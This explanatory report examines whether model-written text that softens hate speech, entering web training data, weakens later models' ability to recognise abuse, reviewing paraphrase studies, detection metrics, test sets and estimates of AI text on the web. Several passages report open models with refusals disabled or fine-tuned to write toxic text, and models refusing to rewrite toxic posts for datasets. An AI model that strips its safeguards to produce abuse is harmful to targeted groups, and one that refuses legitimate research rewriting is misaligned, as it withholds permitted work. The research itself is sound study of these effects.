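# Does sanitised AI-written text weaken later models' grasp of harmful language?

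## The question, and what it means for a model to understand harmful language

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, much of it from the web. Developers train their chatbots not to write harmful language, which includes hate speech (text that attacks or demeans people for belonging to a group, such as a race, religion or sexuality), threats, harassment and other abuse. People are publishing more chatbot-written text on the web, where developers also gather training text for new models. A new model trained on text in which an older model has left out abuse may become worse at spotting abuse written by people. That would matter because platforms and chatbot makers increasingly rely on language models to moderate content.

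### From a softened insult to a weaker model

Suppose that, under a news story about a new hostel for refugees, a reader comments that refugees are vermin and that somebody ought to burn the place down. An editor asks a chatbot to sum up the comments, and it writes, "Some residents expressed strong concerns about the hostel." The editor publishes the summary. Months later a crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects it, and a developer adds it to the training set of a new model. That model learns from a sentence that mentions concerns but leaves out the comparison of people to animals and the call for arson.

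The summary is synthetic text, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote it. It is also sanitised, because it no longer contains the harmful language. That was unintentional here, but developers can also sanitise text on purpose. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) demonstrates a method in which a language model rewrites toxic passages so that they can be used as training data.

One bland summary does no damage. For the worry to come true, all of the following must hold:

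1. Models soften or leave out harmful language regularly, and not just now and then.
2. Sanitised text makes up a sizeable part of training sets, and takes the place of human text instead of merely joining it.
3. Training on that mixture weakens a model's hold on rare language, abuse included. (Researchers call the loss of rare content over repeated rounds of such training model collapse, though *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of the term.)
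4. A model with less exposure to abuse becomes worse at recognising it.
5. No later step in training makes up the loss.

Sanitised posts reduce the number of abusive examples in a training set when they replace original posts, but not when they are added alongside them. Suppose a training set holds a million posts, 10,000 of them abusive. Adding a million sanitised posts halves the abusive share, from 1% to 0.5%, but leaves all 10,000 examples to learn from. Swapping half of the original posts for sanitised ones also halves the share, but removes 5,000 examples. In the hostel example, the reader's comment may well stay online, and the crawler may collect it along with the summary.

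Developers train a model in stages, and a later stage might repair the loss. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, which is where the softened summary enters. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as several thousand posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Fine-tuning on labelled abuse could restore what pretraining missed, or it could only mask the weakness.

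No published experiment appears to have followed this whole process for harmful language, from generating softened text to training a model on it and testing how well that model recognises harmful language. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found none. The nearest study, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), concerns gender bias. The researchers trained a small model on about 28,000 human-written professional biographies, used it to generate new ones, trained it further on those, and repeated the cycle five times. After each round, they tested how well the model identified a person's occupation from a biography and how much its success differed between men and women.

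When the model continued biographies from their first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), the score for the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in one round, while a general-knowledge score barely moved. By the fifth round, the gap score had reached 19.4 and the general-knowledge score had dropped from 42 to 32. In a second version, which generated whole biographies from three human-written samples, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. So the loop can distort a socially sensitive judgement before the usual measures change much, though the effect is not steady. This is weak evidence about abusive language, because biographies of nurses and engineers contain very little abuse that could be lost.

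### Four abilities

"Understanding" harmful language is shorthand for several abilities that a test can measure, and a model may be good at one and bad at another.

Recognition means judging whether a text is harmful. Categorisation means identifying the kind of harmful text, such as a threat, an insult to one person, or hate speech against a group. The categories matter because different rules apply to them. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, count hatred of a protected group as hate speech, but not hatred of capitalists or of things such as cauliflower.

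Explanation means saying why a text is harmful: whom it targets, what it implies, and how the context changes it. The remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no rude words, but most listeners take it to imply that women are less qualified. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) uses this example and reports that the models of the time were fairly good at flagging offensive posts but poor at spelling out what the posts implied. Simple detectors also make mistakes about context. Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It correctly classified 98.6% of statements of open hatred towards a group, but only 15.6% of sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it.

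Production, the ability to write harmful language, is what developers try to suppress. A model can lose it without losing recognition, because the two draw on training in different ways. In ordinary pretraining, each step makes the next token more probable given the tokens before it. An abusive comment in the corpus therefore makes the model more likely to write such comments. It also serves as context for predicting what follows, such as a reply that objects to a slur in the comment. To predict that reply well, the model has to learn something about the comment.

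Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, separated these effects. They took OLMo 1B, a small open model pretrained on a corpus filtered for toxicity, and mixed about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents into its last 4 billion tokens of pretraining. They did not train one version to predict any token that a classifier had marked as toxic or possibly toxic, but they left those tokens in place as context. To measure recognition, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations on online comments. This version was better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones than a copy trained on the same Reddit text in the ordinary way, and it wrote less toxic text. Another copy, trained on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, showed no gain in recognition.

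A model can produce clean output and still recognise harmful language, because post-training can teach it to refuse while leaving intact much of what it learned in pretraining. But sanitised text resembles the non-toxic Reddit sentences more than the masked ones, since the abuse is absent even as context. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that removing toxic documents from pretraining data reduced both a model's ability to recognise toxic language and its tendency to produce it. Chatbots also write a good deal of text *about* abuse, such as moderation policies and explanations of why a stereotype is hurtful. A later model might learn from these to explain harm in general terms but still miss a slur that none of them spells out.

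### Toxicity scores and macro-F1

A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that a classifier assigns to a text. Perspective API defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher score means the classifier is more certain that a text is toxic, not that the text is more severe. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with their own judgements on small samples and found a correlation of 0.83 for human-written web documents but 0.65 for text from GPT-2, an early language model. This weaker match is a problem for any study that uses such scores to judge how sanitised machine-written text is.

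To turn scores into decisions, researchers choose a cut-off, often 0.5. Suppose a detector, meaning a classifier that labels posts, scores 100 posts of which 10 are hateful. Eight posts land above 0.5, and six of those eight are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, is 6/8, or 0.75. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them:

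F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

The same calculation for the harmless posts gives 0.97. Macro-F1, the plain average of the two scores, is 0.82. A hypothetical successor, built on a model that trained on sanitised text, misses three more of the hateful posts but otherwise performs identically.

| | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy | F1, hateful | F1, harmless | Macro-F1 |
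|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 94% | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Successor | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91% | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The successor catches half as much hate, but its accuracy falls by only three points because the 90 harmless posts make up most of the total. Macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight, falls by 0.14. Some studies, including those by Longpre and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, report a different measure called AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC-ROC needs no cut-off, and its values cannot be compared with macro-F1 values.

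### Who wrote the tests

Five test sets recur in the research, and they differ most in where their text comes from.

Sap and colleagues built Social Bias Frames from 44,671 posts that internet users wrote on Reddit, Twitter and hate sites such as Stormfront. Three crowd workers labelled each post for whether it was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied. Pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time, so even a very good model cannot match every label.

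To build the DynaHate dataset, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, employed 20 trained annotators to write entries that a hate speech classifier would get wrong, and retrained the classifier on the results over four rounds. The paper calls the 41,255 entries synthetic, meaning that people made them up. They include many pairs in which a small edit turns a hateful sentence into a harmless one or the reverse. Annotators fooled the first classifier with 54.7% of their entries and the last with 27.7%. In the rounds that recorded the kind of hate, 18% of threatening entries got past the classifier, against 55% of those that praised hateful groups or acts. This difference is one reason to distrust a single recognition score.

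HateCheck consists of 3,728 short cases that Röttger and colleagues built by hand, mostly from templates with a slot for the name of a group. The cases are grouped into 29 tests, 18 of hateful text and 11 of harmless text. The team chose these tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Failing a test points to a specific weakness in a model, but passing one shows much less because real abuse is messier than a template.

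Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to generate *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign. For the toxic half, they prompted GPT-3 with human-written examples from hate forums and Reddit. Human judges could have mistaken 90% of a sample for human writing.

RealToxicityPrompts, from Gehman and colleagues, measures only whether a model produces toxic text. It contains about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages. A model continues each one 25 times, and researchers count how often at least one continuation reaches a toxicity score of 0.5. GPT-3 produced at least one such continuation for half of the non-toxic openings. A model that always wrote harmless continuations would get a perfect result even if it could not recognise a slur.

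All five sets date from 2019 to 2022, and abuse changes over time. *Hatevolution* (2025) reports that, for posts from 2017 to 2022, most language models were worse at detecting hate the later the posts were written.

The answer could depend on whether the test text was written by people or machines. About 98% of the machine-written ToxiGen dataset contains no slurs or profanity, compared with 26% and 30% of two large Twitter collections that Hartvigsen and colleagues list. Sanitised text also contains few slurs. A model that no longer understood slurs, deliberate misspellings and forum jargon might therefore keep its ToxiGen score but fail on posts from Stormfront. The two kinds of text do overlap, since Hartvigsen and colleagues improved classifiers' performance on three human-written datasets by training them on ToxiGen.

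Results from Longpre and colleagues give a first hint that the tests can diverge. They removed one of the more toxic parts of the corpus, a collection of web pages, from a model's pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on each test's training examples. AUC-ROC (out of 100) fell from 90.8 to 90.3 on ToxiGen and from 90.7 to 89.9 on Social Bias Frames. It fell further on DynaHate, from 88.7 to 86.4 in the third round and from 84.1 to 82.5 in the fourth. The differences are small and come from one model per condition. DynaHate's annotators also set out to make it hard, so its scores may fall more after any loss of pretraining text, whoever wrote it.

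## How language models soften or remove harm when they write

Language models often soften harmful language without being asked. In two experiments, published in 2024 and 2025, models asked only to paraphrase turned many hateful or obscene sentences into mild ones. However, a newer model instructed to keep the original tone preserved most of the rudeness, and several open models still write toxic text when prompts encourage it.

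### Why models soften

Post-training is the most obvious cause. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer polite answers, the model can also become more polite in tasks that don't call for it, such as paraphrasing. *What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's figures for the effect of such work, in which toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 6.48% with GPT-3.5 to 0.73% with GPT-4.

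Developers also write rules for their models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists its rules, which include avoiding hateful content directed at protected groups. Another rule requires models to comply when a user asks them to transform restricted or sensitive content, but the examples of sensitive content are erotica and gore. It seems unclear which of the two rules applies to a request to paraphrase a racist post.

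When a model refuses to write or rewrite harmful text, that text is lost altogether, and this probably affects the most harmful material most. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic posts politely because it refused less often than the larger GPT-4o. It still refused some posts, and the researchers dropped those from the dataset. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were reluctant or unable to write explicitly toxic examples, even with prompts designed for the purpose. Refusals can also end up in a dataset as text, where a later model may learn from them. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of model-written polite rewrites, researchers trained a classifier to find and remove refusals.

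Providers can add a filter outside the model that checks each answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. There is little public evidence on how they set these filters. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that records companies' policy documents, quotes an OpenAI safety page on "filtering harmful content and responding with empathy", but the phrase could equally refer to training data or to answers. Researchers who run an open model on their own machines bypass any provider's filter, so any softening in their experiments must come from the model itself or from how they sample words from it.

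That last step can remove rare words even if the model has had no training in politeness. Suppose a model is paraphrasing an insult and gives the next word a 50% chance of being "person", 30% "fool", 12% "individual" and 5% a particular slur, with 3% left for everything else. A common setting called top-p sampling, with p at 0.9, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. The first three words reach 92%, so the model can't choose the slur, which it would otherwise have chosen one time in twenty. Another setting, temperature, can make rare words less likely without excluding them. A temperature of 0.8 raises each probability to the power of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. "Person" then goes from ten times as likely as the slur to about 18 times as likely.

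Language models' tendency to use common wording is visible across whole collections of text. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human responses with those of several models. As the amount of text grew, new words appeared much faster in the human responses than in those from any model tested.

Insults written by language models are also less varied than those written by people. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, asked versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with the refusal mechanism disabled to make neutral sentences toxic. The models complied, but relied heavily on a few words. In one Qwen3 dataset, a single swear word appeared 15,413 times, nearly five times as often as the next most common one. In the human-written data, the top word appeared 6,080 times, less than twice as often as the next. The number of different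 insults fell less sharply, from 390 in the human data to between 293 and 386 in the synthetic sets. So removing refusals does not bring back the variety of human abuse. Post-training may still be partly responsible, because disabling refusals does not undo its other effects on the model.

### Differences in tone between human and model text

Most comparisons of human and machine writing have little to do with abuse, but they give a rough idea of how general the softening is. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025) reviewed 44 studies in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*. The studies that measured how positive or negative a text sounds consistently found more neutral sentiment in machine text, but their results were mixed on whether it also has more positive or less negative sentiment. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) found less fear and anger in AI-written news articles than in human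 ones, while Markowitz and colleagues (2023) found AI-written hotel reviews more emotional than human ones. These findings may conflict partly because news articles and hotel reviews call for different amounts of feeling.

The claim about rudeness is less disputed but also has less evidence behind it. The survey cites only one study for the finding that machine text usually lacks aggressive and rude expressions. Its evidence as a whole also relies heavily on GPT-3.5, used in 25 of the 44 studies, and on English, covered in 40. Scientific papers, news and essays received more attention than social media posts, the genre most relevant to this question. Models also differ in the emotion they express. Among Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the larger ones expressed more negative emotion.

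In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI writing more directly. They asked nine open models to reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. A classifier could tell the models' replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. In a second analysis, based on features such as word length and emoji counts, a toxicity score was among the most useful clues for nearly every model. This shows that the two kinds of reply differed in toxicity, but not which was more toxic. Rude wording is rare in other machine text, which suggests that the human replies were more toxic.

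Pagan and colleagues then gave the models samples of each user's writing and related earlier posts. The replies became harder to identify as AI-written, but on X and Reddit the toxicity score became more important relative to other clues. Matching a person's hashtags and emojis was evidently easier than matching their hostility. Base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions, generally passed as human more often than instruction-tuned models. This fits the idea that post-training flattens tone, but the support is indirect because the classifier responded to the whole style of a reply, not just its rudeness.

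### Paraphrasing 30,000 posts

The fullest study of softening used models that are now a few generations old. In *Delving into Qualitative Implications of Synthetic Data for Hate Speech Detection*, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2024) tested whether paraphrases of real posts could train a hate speech detector. They had three open models (Llama 2 Chat 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct) paraphrase 30,132 labelled posts from Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, 26% of them hateful. The prompt did not mention tone. The researchers discarded badly formatted answers and near copies, and gave each remaining paraphrase the label of its original post.

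Two annotators with expertise in online language and hate speech then judged 3,000 of the outputs, 1,000 from each model, half of them based on hateful posts. Almost half of the outputs no longer matched the original's label, and most of these mismatches were hateful posts that had become harmless. So at least roughly half of the hateful posts must have lost their hatefulness. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement between people, because the originals' labels came from earlier annotators. The two annotators did not relabel the originals, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with those labels.

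A smaller number of posts went the other way. Some were sarcastic remarks that mocked racism, which the models turned into sincere-sounding racist opinions.

The paraphrases also obscured who was under attack. Over a third dropped the reference to the group mentioned in the original. References to gender, race and sexuality were lost most often, and those to religion and disability less often. More than half of the posts that mentioned several kinds of identity kept only one or none when paraphrased.

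Slurs were affected most. Casula and colleagues identified the ten words that best distinguished hateful posts about each kind of group. Slurs and swear words dominated most of the lists for the original posts. The lists for the paraphrases contained no slurs, and words such as "individuals", "woman" and "homosexual" appeared instead. One post that used an obscenity to tell queer feminists to stop was paraphrased as a request to "kindly halt this conduct".

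Refusals account for only a small part of this. Between 5% (Mixtral) and 14% (Llama 2) of outputs failed, either because the model refused or because it described the post instead of paraphrasing it. Llama 2 officially had safety safeguards and the two Mistral models did not, but the Mistral models softened the posts only slightly less. The team ran the models on its own hardware, which rules out a provider's filter as the cause. It also used top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards unlikely words and may therefore have removed some of the slurs. The experiment cannot separate that effect from what the models learned in training.

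All three models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The posts were in English. Two annotators are few for such a subjective judgement, and their agreement on hatefulness was good but imperfect, at 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### Why milder examples improved some scores

A detector trained on softened hate speech should be worse at finding hate speech that hasn't been softened. Casula and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning RoBERTa Large, a classifier model from 2019, on either the original posts or the paraphrases. They measured macro-F1 on held-out original posts and on HateCheck, the collection of short hand-built cases. In another variant, they trained only on paraphrases whose inherited label matched the prediction of a classifier trained on the original posts.

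| Training data | Examples | Labelled hateful | Original test posts | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 30,132 | 26% | .811 | .386 |
| Llama 2 paraphrases | 28,289 | 26% | .769 | .603 |
| Mistral paraphrases | 29,344 | 26% | .772 | .665 |
| Mixtral paraphrases | 29,351 | 26% | .754 | .665 |
| Llama 2, filtered | 20,187 | 2% | .805 | .346 |
| Mistral, filtered | 22,483 | 4% | .808 | .371 |
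| Mixtral, filtered | 22,370 | 3% | .802 | .364 |

Training on paraphrases lowered the detector's score on the original test posts by .04 to .06 but raised its score on HateCheck by more than half. Two smaller classifiers showed the same pattern, and scores also rose on a set of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness.

The inherited labels probably explain much of this. The detector was trained on thousands of bland sentences about women, gay people or immigrants that were labelled "hateful". It may have learned from them to rely less on slurs and more on hostile meaning, which would be an improvement. Casula and colleagues similarly suggest that the paraphrases added variety in wording and made the detector less dependent on particular keywords. They also warn that a detector could come to treat words such as "woman" or "homosexual" as signs of hate. Such a detector would flag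 more posts of every kind, including harmless ones.

HateCheck may reward a detector for flagging more posts, because most of its cases are hateful. For example, on a hypothetical test with 70 hateful and 30 harmless posts, a cautious detector that flags 14 of the hateful posts and 3 of the harmless ones has a macro-F1 of .40. If its cut-off is lowered so that it flags 47 of the hateful posts and 15 of the harmless ones, its macro-F1 rises to .58, although it ranks the posts exactly as before. It is an inference that something like this happened on HateCheck, since we cannot tell from macro-F1 alone how many harmless cases each detector flagged.

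It cannot be the whole explanation. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0 for harmless posts and at most 1 for hateful ones, so its macro-F1 cannot exceed .5. Scores above .6 require some ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

A detector trained on real abuse judged most of the softened posts harmless. Each model had produced roughly 7,500 paraphrases with a hateful label, and the filter kept only about 400 to 900 of them. With so few hateful examples left, detectors trained on the filtered versions scored slightly lower on HateCheck than the detector trained on the original posts. Their scores on the original test posts stayed close to .81, but this is not clear evidence that a few hundred hateful examples are enough, because the filter kept the examples that the first detector already recognised and so passed its judgement on to the new ones.

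In another run, the researchers added the unfiltered paraphrases to the original posts instead of replacing the posts with them. The detector then scored about .81 on the original test posts and between .558 and .619 on HateCheck. The small loss on the original test posts therefore appeared only when softened text replaced the originals.

These gains are unlikely to carry over to pretraining on web text. A web page that mentions "strong concerns" has no label showing that the original text called for arson. RoBERTa was also pretrained on ordinary human text, which probably included many of the slurs that the paraphrases left out. A model pretrained mostly on softened text would not have that advantage.

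### What later models do

A year later, Ferrara and colleagues found similar softening in a commercial model. They collected 599 expressions from dictionaries, emphasising racist, homophobic, transphobic and misogynistic terms, and took 23,347 sentences containing them from a large web corpus. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each sentence three times, again without guidance on tone. It refused outright only 232 times in 70,041 attempts (0.3%). Softened paraphrases are harder to find in a dataset than refusals, which tend to use recognisable phrases.

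Ten linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases, without knowing which was which, on a four-level scale: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and about half had become informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory and 58.9% dropped to a lower level. On average, taboo sentences fell by 1.7 levels and derogatory ones by 0.87.

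The softening looks real, although rating errors could explain part of the fall, because a sentence at the top of a scale can only move down. Errors would push sentences at the bottom of the scale up in the same way, but the formal ones rose by only 0.16 of a level. The size of the softening is harder to measure by machine. When six small open models rated the same sentences, their estimates of the average fall for taboo sentences ranged from 0.6 to 2.33 levels.

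More recent evidence points to less softening, at least when the user asks the model to keep the tone. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied how language models label toxic comments on news sites. In a side experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paraphrased comments containing "you" or a related word, with instructions to preserve their meaning, tone and politeness. Of the comments that human raters had called toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 74.0% of the originals as toxic and 70.2% of the paraphrases that still addressed someone as "you". When Sonnet was the judge, the figures were 78.8% and 76.4%.

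Haiku is a lenient test of whether the harm survived. It flagged 22% of the full set of news comments, while crowd raters found only 7.6% toxic, so it could easily flag a comment that had already lost its worst words. The contrast with GPT-4o mini might come from the instructions, the newer model, the choice of comments or the judge. If the instructions matter most, everyday use will still produce much softened text, because few people who want a quick summary will ask the model to keep the insults.

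### Machine-written text that stays toxic

Some synthetic text is not sanitised. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) gave four small instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-written dataset of statements about minorities. Between 34% and 40% of the responses scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. The researchers intended the prompts as a stress test, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, and Perspective is less reliable on machine text. Training each model further on cleaned-up versions of its own answers cut the rates to between 8% and 22%, so the remaining toxicity depends partly on how much developers do to remove it.

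*ToxiLab* (2024) found, however, that prompting and fine-tuning can make open models write harmful text, and the models that Pletenev and colleagues used no longer refused requests for it. One such model is enough to produce a stream of racist posts, even if the leading chatbots avoid such language.

None of these experiments measures how many hateful machine-written posts people publish, so they cannot show how far such posts offset the softened text. Even a large number might be a poor replacement for abuse written by humans. If the posts resemble the output that Pletenev and colleagues collected, they would give a later model plenty of common swear words but far fewer rare ones.

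## How much model-written text reaches training sets

By August 2026, about a quarter of the pages in the largest public web archive contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share in a new model's training set could be much lower or higher, because developers combine recent pages with many years of older ones, discard most of what they collect, and add synthetic text of their own. Machine-written text is most common on commercial and little-known sites, and appears to be rare in the online arguments where people write much of their abuse.

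### What the web measurements count

Most of the figures come from Common Crawl, a free archive that has published snapshots of the public web since 2008 and is a main source of training data. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025).

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

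Researchers find such pages with AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. (They are unrelated to hate speech detectors.) These programs miss some machine text and flag some human text, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. They counted false alarms on pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and their main AI-text detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages. On collections of text that they knew to be machine-written, it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English. Suppose that a program with these error rates flags 200 pages out of 1,000. If x is the number of AI-written pages, then

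0.725x + 0.045 × (1,000 − x) = 200

which makes x about 228, so the true share is 23% and not 20%. The study's own calculation is more elaborate, with separate false-alarm rates for pages that differ in language, length and type of site.

The result is less certain than the published range of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests, because that range was calculated as if the model's assumptions were true. One assumption is that the AI-text detector catches machine text on the web about as often as it does in the test collections. The researchers added a second detector as an independent check, but according to their model, it did hardly better than chance on real web pages. Other assumptions lower the estimate. For example, the model counts any machine text that was online before 2022 as a false alarm.

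*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower share. Of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, but the figure was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Two other studies come closer to measuring what is new on the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, testing the longest paragraph of each for AI-generated text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for sites whose text is mostly machine-written.

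| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, English only | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third |
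| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | mid-2025 | about 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites with mostly machine-written prose | January to July 2026 | 20.9% |

The estimates differ largely because of the age of the pages sampled. A snapshot contains many pages that people wrote before chatbots existed, and these lower the overall share. Pew's two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in its sample were published after ChatGPT's release. He and Govindan's 20.9% also comes disproportionately from new sites, because they date each site by the oldest of its pages in their sample. Across all the sites they collected from 2020 onwards, the share was 7.3%.

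The studies also differ in what they count as AI-written. Visokay et al. and Dolezal et al. include human text that a model has edited, while He and Govindan try to exclude sites where a model only polished human writing. Another reason He and Govindan's figure is a minimum is that the free AI-text detector they used did not flag any of 67 sites they made with a commercial site builder in September 2026.

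Neither the pages' age nor AI editing clearly explains the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English pages of any age. Both studies used Common Crawl and the same AI-text detector, Open Pangram, a month apart. Pew did not correct its figure for detector errors, but doing so with the error rates above would lower it to about 8% and widen the gap. Pew may have set a stricter cut-off, since its test flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, against 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues. At that 1% false-alarm rate, both results could be right about the same pages only if Pew's test caught about 28% of those written or edited by AI. The samples may also differ, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

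### From web pages to training text

The machine-written share of a training set can be well below the higher estimate of a quarter, because developers usually combine many snapshots. One version of FineWeb-Edu, a large training dataset that Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed, draws on 95 of them. If the share of AI pages rose steadily between the dates that Visokay and colleagues report, and a developer collected pages evenly from January 2019 to August 2026, about 6% of those pages would be AI-written or AI-edited.

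Web pages are also only part of the training data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives their share of the main pretraining data for three openly documented models as 76.9% (OLMo 3), 79.8% (SmolLM3) and 92.6% (Marin). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a share of 40% for Beam, an open model from the company Reflection. If 6% of web pages were AI-written, those pages would make up between 2% and 6% of the training text. The range would be 10% to 22% for a developer whose web pages all came from the August 2026 snapshot.

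These figures are rough because pages vary in length and filters may favour machine text or remove it. There is some evidence that a lot of it gets through. He and Govindan discarded pages that failed the quality filter of Dolma, a large training corpus, before counting. Every machine-written site they found had at least 15 pages that passed.

### Where the machine-written pages are

Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the bottom group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest groups account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. AI text also appeared on 29.5% of .com pages, compared with about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

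Many of these pages exist to make money. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive for 80% of the machine-written sites, compared with 60% of the others. Businesses such as plumbers and clinics use models to fill their sites, while other owners publish in bulk for advertising income. One group of 18 sites, all paid through the same advertising account, had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs.

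A model-written article about a harmless topic, such as eggs, lowers the proportion of abusive text on the web but doesn't remove any of it. Such articles reduce the amount of abuse in a training set only if the developer limits the total amount of text and drops older, abusive pages to make room. Model-written text would be a greater danger in places where people argue, but there is less evidence about those places.

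La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran an AI-text detector on comments posted in 51 large Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. They found little machine-written text, with the least in communities devoted to discussion. In r/politics, it peaked at 1.28% of comments in September 2023. The highest monthly figure in any community was 8.46%, in r/teenagers, but some of those comments may have been wrongly flagged, since the detector also flagged comments posted there before ChatGPT's release, many of them repetitive and without punctuation.

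The true shares are probably higher, since La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as machine-written only if the program gave a probability of 99% or more. Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the overall share. They also excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, because AI-text detectors are unreliable on short texts. This removed about three-quarters of the 38 million comments, including nearly all one-line insults.

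There is little newer evidence. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined about 224,000 comments and found that machine text had not increased faster in information-seeking communities than in others. This comparison would miss an increase that affected all of Reddit equally. The Common Crawl studies cannot fill the gap. Visokay and colleagues warn that their results do not extend to social platforms, many of which the crawler cannot reach. They also note that they score a comment thread as a single document.

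### Positive is not the same as harmless

None of these studies measured toxicity. Dolezal and colleagues came closest by testing whether AI text makes online writing "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful", as 72% of the American adults they surveyed believed. They used a program that rates how positive a text is. AI-written or AI-assisted pages scored 0.70 on average, about twice the 0.34 for other pages.

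Positive sentiment is a poor measure of whether text is free of abuse. A report on a flood is negative but harmless, while a cheerful joke about deporting a minority may score as positive. Page type could also explain part of the difference, because machine text is common on commercial sites and advertisements tend to be upbeat whoever writes them.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were more similar to one another in content than other pages were. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for other pages. This fits the idea that machine text covers a narrower range of subjects and opinions, but the difference is small. Individual writing styles did not become measurably more alike as AI text spread.

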